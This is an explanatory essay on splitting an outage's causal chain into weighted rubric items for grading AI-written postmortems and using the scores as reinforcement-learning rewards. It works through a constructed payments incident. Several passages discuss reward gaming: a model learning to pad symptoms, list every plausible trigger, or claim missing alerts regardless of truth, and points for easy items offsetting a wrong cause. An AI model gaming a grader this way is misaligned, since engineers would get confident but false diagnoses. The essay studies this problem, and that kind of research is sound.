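# Splitting an incident's causal chain into rubric items for partial credit

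## Incidents, rubrics and rewards: the background

An incident is an unplanned failure or degradation of a running software service, such as an online shop's checkout failing or a search engine returning errors. Companies keep engineers on call, and an automatic alert pages one of them when something looks wrong. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) lists the stages of an incident as paging, mitigation, root cause and postmortem (an SRE is a site reliability engineer). During mitigation, engineers restart a program, undo a release or add servers to stop the harm, often before they know what broke.

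*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's first book on reliability, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the actions people took, the root cause or causes, and the follow-up work that should prevent a repeat. Google's teams commonly write one after serious user-visible downtime, any data loss, a slow recovery, or a monitoring failure. Senior engineers then review the draft and ask, among other things, whether the root cause is deep enough, so people were already grading postmortems, without points, long before anyone asked a language model to write one.

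### AI-written postmortems

Writing a postmortem is slow and rather dull because someone has to collect timestamps, find the logs and remember who did what. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas demonstrate, on a simulated outage, a Google tool that gathers the conversation, metrics and logs, builds a timeline, fills in the standard template and proposes follow-up tasks. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers similar tools. Its *Amazon CloudWatch introduces interactive incident reporting* (2025) announced automatic reports with a timeline and an impact assessment. Some weeks later, *Amazon CloudWatch incident reports now support Five Whys analysis* (2025) added a guided chat for "Five Whys", a technique in which a team keeps asking why until it reaches an underlying cause. In March 2026, AWS made an agent that investigates incidents generally available (AWS, 2026). AWS now sells it as Ops Agent and advertises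 that it starts investigating the moment an alert arrives and supplies a root cause analysis.

*AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that organizations using AI coding tools are aiming for up to four times the output, and argues that manual practices cannot keep up with the resulting systems.

Palcuie, who works on reliability at Anthropic, gives the company's model, Claude, the chat channel, the meeting transcript and a template. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 conference talk, Palcuie describes the resulting drafts as readable and convincing, an "80% story", but weak on root causes. Claude settles on one cause where there were several, and it doesn't know the system's history.

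Claude repeatedly misdiagnosed one kind of incident. Anthropic's servers cache intermediate results from earlier computation. When they lose the cache, they have to redo the work, so the graph shows requests roughly doubling just as errors appear. Claude read that graph as a rise in demand and recommended more servers, and Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. This is one engineer's experience with the models of that time, but it shows a kind of report that is hard to grade because it gets the symptom and timing right and the cause wrong. Such a report scores zero if it is marked only right or wrong, and if each causal link is marked separately, it is hard to decide how much credit to give.

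### A constructed incident and its parts

The incident below is constructed, and it serves as the running example from here on.

> At 14:02 a configuration push cuts the payments service's database connection pool from 200 to 20. Payment requests queue, the checkout service times out waiting for them, and 12% of purchases fail. Alerts are set on processor load and error rate in payments, but neither changes. Customer tickets reveal the problem at 14:27.

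A configuration push sends changed settings to the machines that run a service. A connection pool is a fixed set of open database connections that requests borrow and return. With 20 connections instead of 200, a tenth as many requests can use the database at once, and the others wait. Waiting takes almost no processor time, and payments records no error because the timeout happens in checkout. As a result, neither alert fires for 25 minutes while customers fail to buy things.

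The *trigger* is the event that set the incident off, here the push at 14:02. The *root cause* is the fault that a review or a benchmark names as the source, here a pool too small for the traffic. These two are so closely linked that they could be mistaken for one thing. They are easier to tell apart in Google's *Example Postmortem*, which describes an invented outage of a Shakespeare search service. The trigger is a jump in traffic after a new sonnet is discovered. The root causes are that load combined with a leak in the code, which occurs only when someone searches for a word missing from Shakespeare's known works. The leak had been there all along, but it occurred too rarely for anyone to notice. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* also separates the two, with one table for triggers and another for root causes.

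Some engineers distrust the phrase "root cause". *Incidents*, a practitioner's study of several hundred production failures, classifies them by trigger because most have several root causes, and because a trigger may only have exposed the problem. In the payments example, purchases failed because checkout timed out, and checkout timed out because payments answered slowly. Payments was slow because requests were waiting for a connection from a pool that held only 20. A push had cut the pool's limit by 90%, and no check stopped it. A reviewer who wants depth might call the missing check the root cause, while benchmark designers who broke the system by shrinking the pool would name the pool. Where to stop is partly a choice, and whoever writes the reference answer makes it for the grader.

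The *propagation path* is the sequence of components through which the failure spread. Here it runs from the pool to the queue in payments, then to the timeouts in checkout and the failed purchases. Each link is a claim that one thing caused the next. IBM's *Instana의 관측가능성 향상*, a Korean-language article about the company's monitoring product, describes software that builds such a path. The software labels each component as root cause, symptom or unrelated, and records each confirmed link in the form "the failure of A caused the failure of B". IBM's example is a misconfigured connection pool in a payment gateway. A link can be false even when both events happened. In Palcuie's cache incidents, requests and errors both rose, but Claude was wrong about the causal link between them.

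The *detection gap* is the missing or unsuitable monitoring that let the failure go unnoticed or be noticed late. In the example, no alert measured how long requests waited. Papapanagiotou and colleagues think such gaps are built into the usual way of working, because teams add alerts in reaction to past failures and so cover the failures they already know. Google's Detectr system groups complaints from support tickets, forums and social media to find outages that the metrics missed. Some incidents have no detection gap. In Google's Shakespeare example, the monitoring paged an engineer one minute after the outage began, so a rubric item about missing monitoring would not apply.

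The *user-facing symptom* is what customers or callers of the service experienced, such as 12% of purchases failing. Symptoms are usually the easiest part to see, but they can be stated poorly. The *Postmortem Culture* chapter in a later Google book criticizes a sample postmortem whose only number is the duration of the problem, because a reader can't estimate the size of the outage from it.

Grading any of these parts requires a reference answer, and published incident reports contain one for some parts more often than for others. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects 950 public reports from Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. Of these, 911 include a root cause, but only 411 have a separate statement of impact, none of them from Azure or GitHub. A rubric based on such reports could draw on them for some links in the causal chain, but an engineer would need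 to write the reference answers for others.

### Rubrics, weights and judges

A *rubric* is a list of statements about a report, and each statement is an *item*. For the constructed incident, one item could be "The report states that checkout timed out while waiting for payments." A grader marks each item as met or not met, or sometimes on a short scale. An item's *weight* is the number of points it is worth. A *judge* is a language model that does the marking.

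Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model on rubric scores in medicine and science. One of their two ways of scoring is a weighted share:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of items, each w is a weight, and each c is 1 if the answer meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so scores are comparable between a prompt with seven items and one with twenty. Gunjal and colleagues point out that grading an answer as right or wrong is the same formula with a single item. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers and labeled each item by importance. The researchers then turned the labels into numbers by hand: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall", a common error that the answer should avoid. Suppose a rubric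 has one essential, one important and one optional item. An answer that misses only the important one scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. In the researchers' other method, the judge reads the whole list, decides how much each item counts and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

They also ask that each item be self-contained, so that a grader can mark it without looking at anything else. That suits a checklist of medical facts better than a causal chain. Suppose a report writer wrongly blames the payments queue on a surge of shoppers, then correctly says that the queue made checkout time out. A grader judging the checkout item in isolation would mark it as met. An engineer might say that the writer started from a false cause and has explained nothing.

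Designers can respond in a few ways. *Summed scoring* adds up the weights of the items met and keeps the checkout points. *Gated scoring* removes or discounts those points when the report misses an item they depend on. *All-or-nothing scoring* gives credit only if the report meets every item in a group, or in the whole rubric. The concern with summed scoring is *compensation*, where a report makes up for missing an important item by earning points on easier ones. Most engineers want something closer to a *grounded diagnosis*, which is a correct root cause supported by the right path or by evidence that the system inspected.

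Some marking doesn't need a judge. In the nightly tests that Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe, a language model grades an agent's reasoning and the course of its investigation, while ordinary code checks the final fix. The code accepts only an exact match, such as the specific program and version to roll back, and gives no credit for a vague suggestion to "rollback".

### From score to reward

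In reinforcement learning a model writes answers, each answer receives a number known as the reward, and training adjusts the model so that it writes high-reward answers more often. A rubric score can serve as that number. Gunjal and colleagues used it this way with *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same prompt with one another. They drew 16 answers per prompt. If a group has G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

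Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Four postmortems of the same incident with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. Their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4.

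If all the scores in a group are equal, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is the main practical argument for partial credit. On a hard incident, all 16 reports may name the wrong root cause, and right-or-wrong scoring gives them all zero. Scoring by rubric items can still give different scores to the report that traced the path from checkout back to payments and the one that attributed the incident to the network.

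A drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that a minor item can determine the whole update for a prompt if the model's reports all score the same on everything else. Suppose the 16 reports differ on only one item, and a single report meets it. That report's advantage is about 3.9 whether the item weighs 1.0 or 0.1, because the weight multiplies both the numerator and the standard deviation and cancels out. Weights matter only when several items vary within the same group.

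Standard GRPO applies the advantage to the whole answer. If a report earns its points with an accurate account of the symptom, training also reinforces the report's mistaken paragraph about the cause. Splitting the rubric into items makes the score more detailed, but training still doesn't credit each sentence for the points it earned.

### Agreement, and two questions

All of this relies on the marks being sound, and the usual check is to have a judge and an engineer mark the same reports and compare. The plain percentage of matching marks can mislead. If nearly every report meets an item, two graders who mark "met" almost every time will agree often without reading closely. *Kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

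κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of reports on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same overall rate of "met" marks but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two graders score the same 100 reports. Each marks an item as met in 90 of them, and their marks agree in 84. By chance they would both mark "met" in 81% of cases and both mark "not met" in 1%, so the expected chance agreement, pₑ, is 0.82 and kappa is 0.11. If each had marked the item as met in 50 reports, the same 84 agreements would give a kappa of 0.68. Most reports probably get the user-facing symptom right, so an item on it is likely to resemble the first case, while an item on the root cause of a hard incident may be closer to the second.

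The evidence on scoring a causal chain link by link concerns both whether the score matches engineers' judgment of the same report and what a model learns to write when that score is its reward. Agreement with engineers doesn't settle what a model will learn, because a score can rank today's reports much as engineers would and still leave easy points for a model to find over thousands of attempts. The model could learn to describe symptoms at length, list every plausible trigger, or add a line about missing alerts whether or not any were missing.

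The answers matter beyond grading because Carlesso and Medrano Llamas look forward to feeding finished postmortems back into Google's models as training data. Palcuie warns about this feedback loop. Anthropic's engineers have Claude insert a to-do note at each point of uncertainty, and they don't treat a postmortem as official until a person has resolved all the notes.

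## What reviews of real incidents imply for writing the items

Rubric writers usually start from a real incident's postmortem. Google's template has separate fields for impact, root causes, trigger, resolution and detection, then follow-up tasks, lessons and a timeline. Those fields supply reference answers for the trigger, the root cause and the user-facing symptom. The propagation path has no field, so in the Shakespeare example a reader has to piece it together from the root-cause paragraph and from timeline entries about crashing servers. The detection field records what raised the alarm, so a detection gap would have to appear elsewhere, most likely in the list of things that went wrong.

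### Triggers and root causes

Google's teams all fill in the same fields in their postmortems, so the company can count the answers. In a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017, Google found that 37% of outages began with a binary push (a release of new program code) and 31% with a configuration push. The next most common trigger, a change in user behavior, accounted for 9%. If a model's incidents resembled Google's, it could blame "a recent change" without investigating and be right about two-thirds of the time, so an item that credits that answer would often reward a guess.

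Broad root-cause categories are somewhat harder to guess, but they depend on who drew them up. Google attributed 41% of outages to software, 20% to failures of the development process and 17% to complex system behaviors. Microsoft researchers used a different scheme in *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022), a study of severe incidents in a large cloud service. Satarin's 2023 slides of the same title give the study's figures for 152 incidents in Microsoft Teams, a chat and meetings product. Code bugs caused 27.0% of them, failures in other services that Teams depends on 16.4%, infrastructure 15.8%, deployment errors 13.2% and configuration bugs 12.5%. The payments incident would probably be a configuration bug in the Microsoft scheme, but it could be a process failure in Google's, since no check stopped the push. Both labels are reasonable, so it is better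 for the item to describe the event and leave the category out.

The Teams figures also show that the action that ended an outage is weak evidence of what caused it, and so a poor source for the reference answer. About 40% of the incidents came from code or configuration bugs, yet engineers stopped nearly 80% of all incidents without fixing code or configuration. They most often rolled back a change (22.4%) or altered the infrastructure (21.1%). Suppose the payments engineers had started more copies of the service, each with its own pool of 20 connections. Purchases would have recovered, and a rubric writer who inferred the cause from the fix would have written "too few servers", the same mistake Claude kept making in Palcuie's cache incidents.

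### What a link has to assert

For the propagation path, the most useful guide is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, an older theoretical paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. It distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and it can lie dormant until some input activates it.

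They also describe how an error in component A can cause one in component B. The error spreads inside A until it reaches the point where A serves B, and A's service becomes incorrect. The incorrect service is an external fault for B and produces an error inside it.

In the payments example, the fault is the limit of 20 connections. It would have stayed dormant if no more than 20 requests had needed a connection at once. The error is the growing queue. Payments then fails by answering late, which leaves checkout with calls it can't complete. Checkout fails when it gives up on those calls and the customer's purchase doesn't go through. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish errors of content from errors of timing, and this was one of timing because payments gave correct answers too late.

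A link item therefore has to specify what the first component did wrong and how that affected the second. An item that rewards a report for naming payments and checkout specifies neither. A report could earn that credit by claiming that checkout kept retrying its timed-out calls and overloaded payments, even though this reverses cause and effect.

A rubric item for a causal link also needs evidence that the failure actually spread from one component to the next, which a diagram of the system can't provide. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never become failures, because redundancy absorbs them or because the system never uses the faulty part of its state. If checkout had been able to switch to a second payment provider, the same slow responses might have harmed nobody.

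A Cloudflare outage is a real incident similar to the exhausted pool. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* recounts that a file doubled in size and exceeded the software's limit, and the software failed. The blog calls this pattern saturation and observes that every complex system has limits. "The system hit a limit" would be a safe guess for many incidents, so a checkable item names the limit and what reached it.

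### Wording the five items

Google's advice on follow-up tasks also applies well to rubric items. Its reviewers criticize tasks that begin with "Improve" or "Make better", because people can interpret them differently and can't measure success. They prefer tasks with a verifiable end state, such as adding an alert when more than a given percentage of machines are gone. Likewise, a judge should be able to point to a sentence in the report and decide whether it matches the item.

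Five items cover the causal chain of the payments incident: T for the trigger, P1 and P2 for the two links of the path, D for the detection gap and S for the symptom.

| Item | Wording a judge can check | Wording that fails |
|---|---|---|
| T | The report states that a configuration push cut the payments connection pool from 200 to 20, or by about 90%. | The report attributes the incident to a recent change. |
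| P1 | The report states that payments answered slowly because requests were waiting for a free database connection. | The report identifies payments as an affected service. |
| P2 | The report states that checkout's calls timed out because payments answered too slowly. | The report discusses the relationship between payments and checkout. |
| D | The report states that no alert covered the waiting time for connections, or another measure that rose, and that customer tickets revealed the problem. | The report identifies gaps in monitoring. |
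| S | The report states that some purchases failed and puts the share between 10% and 15%. | The report describes the impact on customers. |

T connects the trigger to the root cause. A report that finds the exhausted pool but blames a surge of shoppers misses T but can still meet P1, which seems fair, since the writer got that link right. T allows "by about 90%" so that a judge doesn't reject a correct report for not saying "from 200 to 20." T also doesn't mention the engineer who made the push. Google wants the root-cause section to focus on what went wrong, not who did it, so giving points for a name would reward a detail that reviewers would strike out.

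The table doesn't cover reports that list several possible causes. A report might list a configuration push, a traffic surge and a network fault, and so include the right answer without choosing it. One solution is to add to T that the report must present the push as at least the most likely cause. This is better than requiring the report to present it as the definite cause, because Anthropic's engineers want Claude to mark its uncertainty, and an item that penalized all hedging would discourage that.

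P1 and P2 each contain one causal claim. If a rubric writer merged them into "the exhausted pool slowed payments, which made checkout time out", the judge would have no accurate way to score a report that got only half of it right. The failing version of P1 gives credit for naming a service without saying what it did. Any report on this incident would mention payments, if only because payments appears in checkout's timeout messages.

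S includes a range because Google prefers a well-informed estimate of impact to no number. In the Shakespeare example, the impact field lists about 1.21 billion lost queries and no lost revenue, so a reader can judge the outage at once. If nobody recorded the share of failed purchases, the rubric writer should drop the number from the item and keep the rest.

### The detection item

D looks like the other four in the table, but it is a different kind of claim.

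For a start, it often doesn't apply. In the Teams study, as Satarin reports, detection had not failed in 52.0% of the incidents. The researchers couldn't tell in another 11.8%, even though they had already dropped about 35% of incidents for lack of a complete postmortem. That leaves roughly 36% with an identifiable detection failure:

| What went wrong with detection | Share of the 152 incidents |
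|---|---|
| Bug in a monitor | 10.5% |
| No monitor | 8.6% |
| Gap in the recorded data | 8.6% |
| Monitoring could not detect it | 4.6% |
| Effect outside the service | 4.0% |

A generic item such as "The report identifies gaps in monitoring" would reward a false statement in about half of these incidents. For those incidents, the rubric could instead include an item requiring that the report not invent monitoring gaps.

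When D does apply, it is a claim that an alert didn't exist. The other items are about events that leave traces, such as a push record, a queue, a burst of timeouts or a drop in completed purchases. No log entry records a missing alert, so both the report writer and whoever writes the reference answer have to check the list of configured alerts to support D.

D also contains a counterfactual. The phrase "no alert covered the waiting time" matters only if such an alert would have fired before the customers' tickets arrived at 14:27, which depends on its settings. An alert that fires after 30 minutes of slow waits would have fired no earlier than 14:32, five minutes after the tickets. Alerts on other measures could also have worked. Checkout's timeouts and the number of failed purchases also rose, and an engineer could sensibly name either as the thing to watch, so the wording in the table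 allows "another measure that rose".

Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Is Better Than Cure*, give the best picture of what these gaps look like. They studied incidents from more than 300 Microsoft services in 2022 whose early symptoms the existing monitors had missed, and classified 579 of the repairs engineers made afterwards by the gap each one fixed. In 40.4% of the repairs, the data existed but no alert used it. In 18.1%, the data was missing or unsuitable. Another 12.8% fixed alerts with faulty logic, such as a threshold set too high, 10.0% fixed alerts that covered too little, and 5.9% fixed buggy monitors.

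The constructed incident could belong to any of three of those groups. If payments recorded how long requests waited, the team lacked an alert on that data. If it didn't, the team lacked the data itself. And if the team's existing error-rate alert should have covered checkout as well as payments, its coverage was too narrow. A D item that required one of these labels would grade the report on a detail that the incident description doesn't settle.

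Two people who labeled such repairs independently reached a kappa of 0.95, which is near-perfect agreement. But they were classifying repairs that someone had already chosen and finished. Deciding from the incident alone which alert was missing is harder, and the kappa is little evidence of how well people would agree on that. The method also can't show that the alert the engineers added was the only one that would have worked. When Ganatra and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, assign the same labels, it was right on 72.9% of a test set. Current models would presumably do better, though they would also have the finished repair to help them.

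Among the new alerts, 45% covered behavior specific to one service and 11% covered capacity, meaning the use of fixed-size resources such as connection pools. A model could guess "add a health check" without knowing anything about the incident, but a service-specific alert takes some investigation, which favors rubric items that name the measure.

A rubric writer can make D easier to judge by listing with it which alerts existed, which measurements changed, and when people first learned of the problem. The judge can then fail a report that calls for a lower alert threshold on processor load, because processor load never changed. The judge still has to assume sensible settings for the missing alert.

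D should give credit for the finding but none for the recommendation "add an alert". In a footnote to the Shakespeare postmortem, Google warns against adding narrow alerts by reflex when tests could catch the problem earlier. The Teams data also supports this. Code bugs caused 70% of the incidents that had no monitor, and Satarin concludes that testing should be improved for code changes.

An injected fault doesn't provide a label for D, because whether an alert existed depends on how the tester set up the monitoring. With an alert on waiting time, the same shrunken pool would have triggered a page within minutes, and there would be no gap to report. The other items are easier to label. A tester who shrinks the pool on purpose knows the correct answer for T and can measure failed purchases for S, and some benchmarks also label the path.

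Detection matters too much to engineers to leave D out, though that would be easier. Ganatra and colleagues found that incidents reported by customers took about 10.7 times as long to detect as those reported by monitors. About 27% of the incidents with missed symptoms became outages.

### The objection to a single chain

All five items assume that the incident has a causal chain. Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago who wrote about safety, denies this in *How Complex Systems Fail*. He argues that complex systems have so many layers of defense that a catastrophe requires several small failures, each necessary but sufficient only in combination. He therefore calls it "fundamentally wrong" to name one of them the root cause, and attributes the habit to a social need to blame something specific.

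John Allspaw brought the argument to web operations. In Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (2012), he compares the usual postmortem to a line of dominoes, with events picked in hindsight and the surrounding circumstances left out. He considers even the "Swiss cheese" model too linear. That model pictures an accident as a path through holes in several layers of defense, and it can encourage people to think that plugging one hole will protect them.

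One of Google's outages fits Cook's description well. Automation that was retiring a rack of machines erased their disks and then failed on a later step, so the engineers ran it again. By then the list of machines to retire was empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as "no filter". Within minutes it had erased every machine of that type in the world. Google attributes the outage to the bug combined with insufficient rate limits. A chain of events can run from the second attempt through the empty list to the erased disks, but it leaves out the rate limits, because they were too weak all along and no event changed them.

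The payments incident has the same structure. Purchases failed because of the push, but also because no check stopped it, traffic needed more than 20 connections, and checkout timed out before payments could respond. The five items cover the push but not the missing check.

The factual part of the objection seems right, although Cook's treatise makes general claims from long experience and offers no counts. The Teams study can't test those claims because it gives each incident a single root-cause category. But Avižienis and colleagues, who draw causal chains themselves, also observe that system failures often turn out to involve several coexisting faults, and *Incidents* found that most production failures have several root causes.

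The items are still true, though. The push did shrink the pool, and slow payments did make checkout time out, whatever else was also necessary. But a report that meets all five items may not have explained the incident. A rubric built on one chain would give full marks to the single-cause reports that Palcuie complained about.

### Graphs, alternative paths and contributing factors

The most direct reply is to replace the chain with a graph, which handles joint causes well because several arrows can lead to the same event. "Checkout timed out" would have one arrow from the slow answers and another from the short timeout setting, and an item could require both causes. A graph can also show a loop, such as retries from checkout lengthening the queue that caused the timeouts.

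But someone still has to decide where the graph stops. Kitchen Soap's *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014) argues that investigators construct causes by choosing where to start and stop asking. It quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson on why they stop, and none of her reasons is a fact about the outage: the event is of a familiar kind, it departs from a standard, someone can do something about it, the information runs out, or the answer is politically acceptable. Investigators make this choice once for a chain but on every branch of a graph.

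A second option is to accept several paths. If one reviewer traces the incident back to the small pool and another to the missing check, the rubric can include both versions and score the report against whichever fits best. The judge should compare the report with each path as a whole, because otherwise a report could earn points from both versions for a story that neither reviewer believes. This approach helps when engineers are known to disagree, but a correct explanation that nobody anticipated still scores badly.

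The third is to add an item for each contributing factor, for example "The report states that no check limited how far a push could reduce the pool." This would give some credit to reports that identify causes beyond the first. But many contributing factors are missing safeguards, such as a check, a rate limit or a backup provider. Like D, each of those items asserts an absence and a counterfactual, and each needs a reference answer that an injected fault doesn't supply. The list also has no natural end, and a long one favors reports that mention everything.

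None of these changes would satisfy Allspaw completely. His blog, Kitchen Soap, recommends asking people how they did their work, to learn why an action made sense at the time. In the payments incident, that means asking the person who set the limit to 20 why it looked right. Perhaps it was the correct value for a test environment. If only that person remembers the reason, a rubric can't include it unless someone has interviewed them.

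Cook's argument also complicates scoring. If every factor was necessary, removing any one would have prevented the incident, so the causal structure gives no reason to award more points for one than for another. Whoever sets the weights needs another basis, such as which factors the team can fix.

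## How weights, order and all-or-nothing rules change the ranking of reports

Suppose the rubric writer weights the five items at 3 points for T, 2 each for P1, P2 and D, and 1 for S. The rough grounds are that the trigger matters most and almost every report gets the symptom right. Three reports on the payments incident then come in.

- Report A explains that a configuration push cut the pool, that payments slowed down while requests waited for connections, that checkout timed out, and that 12% of purchases failed. It never mentions alerts, so it misses only D.
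- Report B blames a database upgrade for making every query slow. After that it is accurate: slow payments made checkout time out, no alert covered those timeouts, customer tickets revealed the problem, and 12% of purchases failed. It meets P2, D and S.
- Report C states that a push cut the pool from 200 to 20 and that 12% of purchases failed, with nothing in between. It meets T and S.

Most engineers would rank A first. It is less obvious whether B or C should come second, and the scoring rule determines their order, often without anyone intending it.

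### Adding up the points

Summed scoring, which Gunjal and colleagues used, adds the weights of the items a report meets and divides the sum by the total weight, W. Here W is 10, so A scores 0.8, B 0.5 and C 0.4.

B comes second despite naming the wrong cause, because D and S together earn it three points, which offset the three it loses on T. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training in medicine and other fields, attributes this kind of compensation to adding up fixed points for each item, however hard the item is. Anyone who reads the customer tickets can probably earn S, while T requires finding the right push among all of that day's changes.

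Sums also produce ties. Five items have 32 possible combinations of marks, but these weights allow only 11 different scores, and six of the combinations score 0.5. One of the six is a report that gets only T and P1, which few engineers would consider exactly as good as B. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ranked sets of answers by adding up a small judge model's confidence in each item, and 75.3% of the sets came out entirely correct. When they first rounded the confidence to met or not met, the figure fell to 31.4%, because rounding creates many ties and a tie between unequal answers counts as an error.

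Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026), in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, add up points to score an AI agent that repairs faults in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines under shared management software. The agent earns 0.20 for detecting the fault, 0.30 for diagnosing it, 0.30 for fixing it and 0.20 for causing no new harm. They reasonably argue that an agent that detected, diagnosed and partly fixed an incident before time ran out shouldn't score zero. But under their weights, an agent that detects the fault and happens to fix it despite a wrong diagnosis can score 0.70, the same as one that detects and diagnoses it correctly but can't fix it, if neither causes new harm.

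### All-or-nothing scoring

All-or-nothing scoring over the whole rubric multiplies the marks, each of them 1 or 0:

whole-rubric score = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ

A, B and C all score zero, A because it leaves out the alerts. This scoring is defensible if a company publishes reports without a person reading them and would rather hold back any incomplete one.

Whole-rubric scoring is a poor reward for training, though. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes that a GRPO reward should vary whenever answers differ in quality and shouldn't reduce partial credit to pass or fail, and whole-rubric scoring meets neither condition here.

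Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability that a group of pass-or-fail answers teaches the model nothing because all of them pass or all of them fail:

probability of no lesson = pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

Here G is the number of answers and p is the chance that any one of them passes. If a model meets each of the five items half the time, independently, p is 1/32, and about 60% of groups of 16 reports provide no training signal because every report gets the same score. Short rubrics can have the same problem. On a large collection of math problems with a single right-or-wrong mark, Bay and Yearick put the rate at 44% for groups of eight.

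A milder version applies the rule within groups of items:

grouped score = (W₁m₁ + W₂m₂ + …) / W

Each W in the numerator is the total weight of one group, and each m is 1 if the report meets every item in that group and 0 otherwise. Suppose T, P1 and P2 form one group worth 7 points, while D and S stay separate. A grader might group them this way because an explanation with a missing link doesn't explain the incident. A still scores 0.8, B scores 0.3 and C scores 0.1.

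Under the group rule, B loses only the two points for P2, while C loses all three points for the correct trigger. The rule was meant to be strict about causes, but it leaves the report with the wrong cause well ahead of the one with the right trigger. C would still score 0.1 even if its writer added a correct P1.

Grouping also changes which improvements pay. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* derives the expected gain from a small rise in the chance of meeting one item, on the simplifying assumption that items are independent. The gain per unit of probability is the group's share of the total weight, multiplied by the chance of meeting everything else in the group. For P2 that is

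0.7 × (chance of T) × (chance of P1)

compared with a flat 0.2 under summed scoring. A model that gets T and P1 right 90% of the time gains about 0.57 per unit, nearly three times as much as under the sum. A model that gets each right 30% of the time gains only 0.06. The two rules pay the same when the chances of T and P1 are each about 53%. The independence assumption is a poor fit for a causal chain, since a writer who finds the shrunken pool will often get T and P1 together, so these numbers are only a guide.

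The study's proposed method also gives each group a *failure clause*, a condition that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. In the payments rubric, the clause could void the causal group if a report lists several rival causes without choosing the most likely one. Group scores are still added together, so B keeps its 0.3 from D and S.

### Three meanings of order

A rubric writer who wants a scoring rule between a plain sum and an all-or-nothing group will probably need to make some items depend on others. That requires an order, and "order" has three easily confused meanings here.

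One is the order of events in time. The push came at 14:02, and customer tickets revealed the problem at 14:27. A cause has to come before its effect, so timing can rule out a suspected cause but can't confirm one. Suppose the database upgrade in report B finished at 13:50. The upgrade is a plausible cause because it came before the failures and payments depends on the database, but it is the wrong one if queries ran at normal speed once they had a connection.

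A causal claim also has a direction. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which describes an AI system for diagnosing incidents, requires each link to have a source, a target, the condition that spread the failure and the effect on the target. A report that swaps the source and target still names both, but its claim is false. The system's instructions also treat timing separately from causation, with one check for whether a change happened before the symptoms and a requirement for a causal path from the change to the application that raised the alert.

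The last is a scoring prerequisite, a rule that one item earns its full credit only if the report also meets another. Prerequisites don't have to follow the order of events or the causal links between them. A rubric writer who turns the arrows in a causal chain into prerequisites has made a scoring decision, perhaps without noticing.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prerequisites from "activation" links, which determine whether an item applies. For example, a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. D also applies only sometimes, but whether it does depends on the incident, not the report, so the rubric writer can settle it before any report arrives.

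### Hard and discounted gates

A gated score adds one more factor to the sum:

gated score = (w₁c₁g₁ + w₂c₂g₂ + … + wₖcₖgₖ) / W

The gate g is 1 if the item has no prerequisite or the report meets the prerequisite. Otherwise, g is 0 under a *hard gate* and some fraction r under a *discounted gate*. Setting r to 1 makes the score the plain sum.

Suppose P1 depends on T, and P2 depends on P1. A and C keep their scores of 0.8 and 0.4. Under a hard gate, B loses its two points for P2 and falls to 0.3, below C. Under a discounted gate, B scores 0.3 + 0.2r, so it ranks above C when r exceeds 0.5.

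| Scoring rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| All-or-nothing, whole rubric | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All-or-nothing group of T, P1 and P2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Hard gate | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Discounted gate | 0.8 | 0.3 + 0.2r | 0.4 |

The choice of r can therefore decide the ranking, and nothing about the incident determines what r should be. Lv and colleagues use 0.6 by default for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. B would score 0.42 with a weak prerequisite, which is above C, and 0.34 with a strong one, which is below C. When two people checked 180 of the study's links, they found that 91.7% were valid and that 87.3% of the valid ones had the right type. Roughly one valid link in eight therefore had the wrong type, and a mistake of that kind could reverse B and C here.

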